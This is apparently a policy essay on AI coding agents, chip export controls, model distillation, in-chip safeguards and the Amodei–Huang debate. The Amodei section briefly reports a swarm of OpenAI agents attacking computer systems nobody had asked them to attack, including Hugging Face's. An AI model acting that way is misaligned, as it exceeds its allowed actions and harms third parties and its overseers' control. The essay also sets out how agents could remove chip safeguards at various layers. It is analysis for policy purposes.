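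In April 2026, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Nvidia is in a sense a software company, because it sends a layout file to TSMC and other companies make the chips, the memory and the racks. Patel suggested that AI might make Nvidia's product as cheap to copy as other software. Huang replied that something still has to "transform electrons to tokens".

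Even if AI made Nvidia's designs easy to match, someone would still have to manufacture the chips. TSMC and the memory makers would become more important as chokepoints, because fewer of the other steps would be difficult.

### Leaders use the same agents

Nvidia's Ian Buck told Computer Weekly that AI coding is "actually accelerating CUDA adoption". Buck has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because Nvidia's own engineers use agents too. The Next Web also argues that agents, which threaten Nvidia's current software advantage, could give it a new one.

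Agents can still narrow the software gap at first, as they may for AMD, because worse software leaves more to improve. Once both sides have good kernels, the follower loses this advantage, and the side with more chips can run more agents.

### Model access as a control

A government that can't stop a company from replacing its tools might try to withhold the AI agents the company would use to replace them. Anthropic wants policymakers to restrict Chinese access to American models. It describes two scenarios for 2028, and in the pessimistic one, Chinese laboratories approach parity partly because they keep using American models for AI research. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the case for controlling design software: if a model is a tool for building better models, access to it is worth restricting.

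An AI company can cut off customers who use a model on its servers, but they keep the work the model has already finished. A Chinese company that had used Claude to port its software to Ascend would lose Claude's help with future ports but could still use the software it had already ported.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes access still harder to control. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. Writing kernels should be especially easy to learn this way, because a laboratory can run each kernel on its own chips and keep only those that are correct and fast.

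Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal and AI companies to share information about suspicious accounts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on the subject by May 2026. Anthropic also points out that distillation takes compute, so chip controls limit it to some extent. They probably limit it more for a general-purpose model than for a narrow skill such as writing kernels, which needs fewer examples.

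Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the control further. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private, but that mainly affects foreign users. The laboratories can still use these models themselves, and the Chinese government can arrange for Huawei to get access.

A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that denying rivals the best American models keeps the United States ahead. This criticism is mostly right for porting, because a ban delays a restricted company only until the models it can get are good enough for the job. A ban matters more for AI research, where a slightly better model may find methods that a weaker one would miss.

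### Safeguards inside the chip

Governments could also require chips to have built-in controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills linked to the annual US defence bill, including the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, that act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export.

Nvidia already has software called Fleet Intelligence. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that it helps detect and prevent smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The company plans to use it with foreign firms that rent out AI chips and to cover more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes (*NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Huang also told the senators that no company can stop smuggling alone.

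One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × response time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server's message within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres from that server. If a smuggler moved the chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, its answer to a server in Singapore would take at least 45 milliseconds, and no software could make the signal travel faster.

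But the server also has to verify that the answer comes from the right chip. If the driver produces the answer, the smuggler can leave a copy of the driver running on a computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. If the chip signs the answer with a secret key in its circuits, the copy can't produce a valid answer unless someone extracts the key. How well a safeguard holds up against better coding agents therefore depends mainly on whether it is in software or hardware.

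| Place of the safeguard | How an agent might remove it | What the agent would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Program that trains or runs the model | Port the model to a program without it | Nothing |
| Driver | Write a new driver | Any functions that the firmware keeps locked |
| Firmware, the code stored on the chip or its board | Find a security flaw | The chip maker's signing key |
| Circuits | Find a flaw that software can exploit | The equipment to read or alter the silicon |

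Nvidia has already tried a limit of this kind. Its RTX 3060 graphics card, released in February 2021, used the driver and firmware to slow the card down when someone mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A few weeks later Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the limited cards. None of this required AI agents. A Chinese company with thousands of smuggled accelerators would have a much stronger incentive than hobbyist miners to remove such a limit, and agents would make it easier to find flaws.

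Porting can let customers avoid a safeguard without breaking it. A customer who dislikes Nvidia's tracking can move to a chip without any, and easy porting removes the main obstacle to switching. Today the United States could cover most of the world's leading AI chips by regulating a handful of American designers. If agents allowed hundreds of companies in many countries to design accelerators, regulators would have to check hundreds of safeguards, including some that inexperienced designers had built badly.

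Foundries could do some of this checking if, for example, a government forbade TSMC to make an accelerator without an approved security circuit. But BIS has found that foundries often can't work out a chip's performance from its design file, and confirming that a security circuit works would be at least as hard. The requirement also wouldn't cover chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes. Safeguards in chips can therefore help a government track American hardware, but they can't limit what a country does with hardware it designs and makes itself.

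### Amodei's case for tight controls and a slower frontier

Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's access to chips while slowing its own AI development. His reasons include the speed of AI self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used it to make AI safer.

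Amodei proposes three steps: giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, setting limits that AI companies in democracies agree on, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

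Export controls let American companies wait this long without losing their lead. If they are six months ahead and each new model adds a full 90-day delay, two delays would use up the lead. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure, would cover four to eight. Each wait would set companies back by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with older models. But as Rhodium Group notes, the argument holds only if something also slows China down.

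Amodei's plan is weakest in its third step, which needs China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports Chinese researchers' objection that Amodei wants cooperation and containment at once. Anthropic answers that the United States can negotiate best from a large lead. That may be true, but China has little reason to join a pause if it expects the United States to use it to stay ahead. Controls don't rule out all cooperation. The White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for AI incidents, though China would have to give up far less for a hotline than for a slowdown.

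Amodei has also drawn criticism at home. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace it wants to help set. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Both are reasonable, and Karpf's is a good argument for having governments rather than AI companies set the limits, but neither affects the point that a longer lead makes a slowdown easier.

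### Huang's case for selling chips to China

Huang argues that restrictions protect Huawei. If American companies can't sell AI chips in China, Huawei gets a large market to itself and can use the income and experience to improve its products and set technical standards. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, Huang compared this with the loss of American leadership in 5G mobile networks. He argues that it would be better to sell China good chips but offer the best ones to American customers first, so that the world's AI continues to run on American technology.

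People outside Nvidia make similar arguments. A Tech Policy Press article describes Huawei as the main beneficiary of the controls, and Federal Reserve researchers cited by Lawfare found that Chinese firms turn to suppliers outside the United States to fill the gaps. But Anthropic points out that China's big programmes to support its chip industry began years before the controls. The controls have probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway.

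Contrary to Huang's argument, buying American chips may not keep China dependent on them. Beijing is itself discouraging such purchases. Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling all the H200 chips its US licences covered, and those it did ship to China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Coding agents weaken dependence further. A Chinese company could use Nvidia's chips to train its models for several years, then have agents move its software to Huawei's chips once Huawei could supply enough.

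Easier porting also makes one of Huang's fears less serious. In the interview with Patel, Huang warned that Chinese models designed to run best on Huawei's hardware would put American technology at a disadvantage, but agents could port those models to Nvidia's chips too.

The Hudson Institute notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Their statements are strong evidence that controls slow China now, whatever effect they have on its chip industry later. Huang, who valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion in 2025, also has a financial interest. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits to the detriment of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The accusation doesn't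 refute Huang's argument about Huawei, whose validity depends on whether China stays dependent.

### Institutions as the limit on speed

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that capability alone determines how fast AI changes the world. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will take much longer to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

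Chip design fits this view well in some respects, because foundries are slow to trust new tools and wafers take months to make. If these delays set the pace, a sudden jump in AI capability would weaken the controls only gradually, and governments would have time to respond.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Kernels and circuits are easier to test than decisions about which research to do. In their first evaluations of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that agents wrote. If agents remain poor at such work, the loop will give developers better software but not agents that can run AI research on their own.

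They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour defences that don't depend on restricting access to AI. Better protection against cyberattacks, for example, would help whether the attacker used an American model or a Chinese one. This part of their position is sound, because open-weight models and distillation make limits on access easy to get around.

Their view is less convincing for the loop itself, because the loop depends on few institutions. A laboratory that improves its own kernels and uses them to train its next model doesn't have to wait for hospitals, schools or courts to change. It controls the code, the chips and the decision to use them. Most of the work also consists of tasks whose results can be verified, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI is improving fast at these. Outside the laboratory, a government under pressure can overrule cautious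 institutions. China, for example, could order a foundry to accept a domestic design tool, although it couldn't make the foundry produce more wafers than its machines allow.
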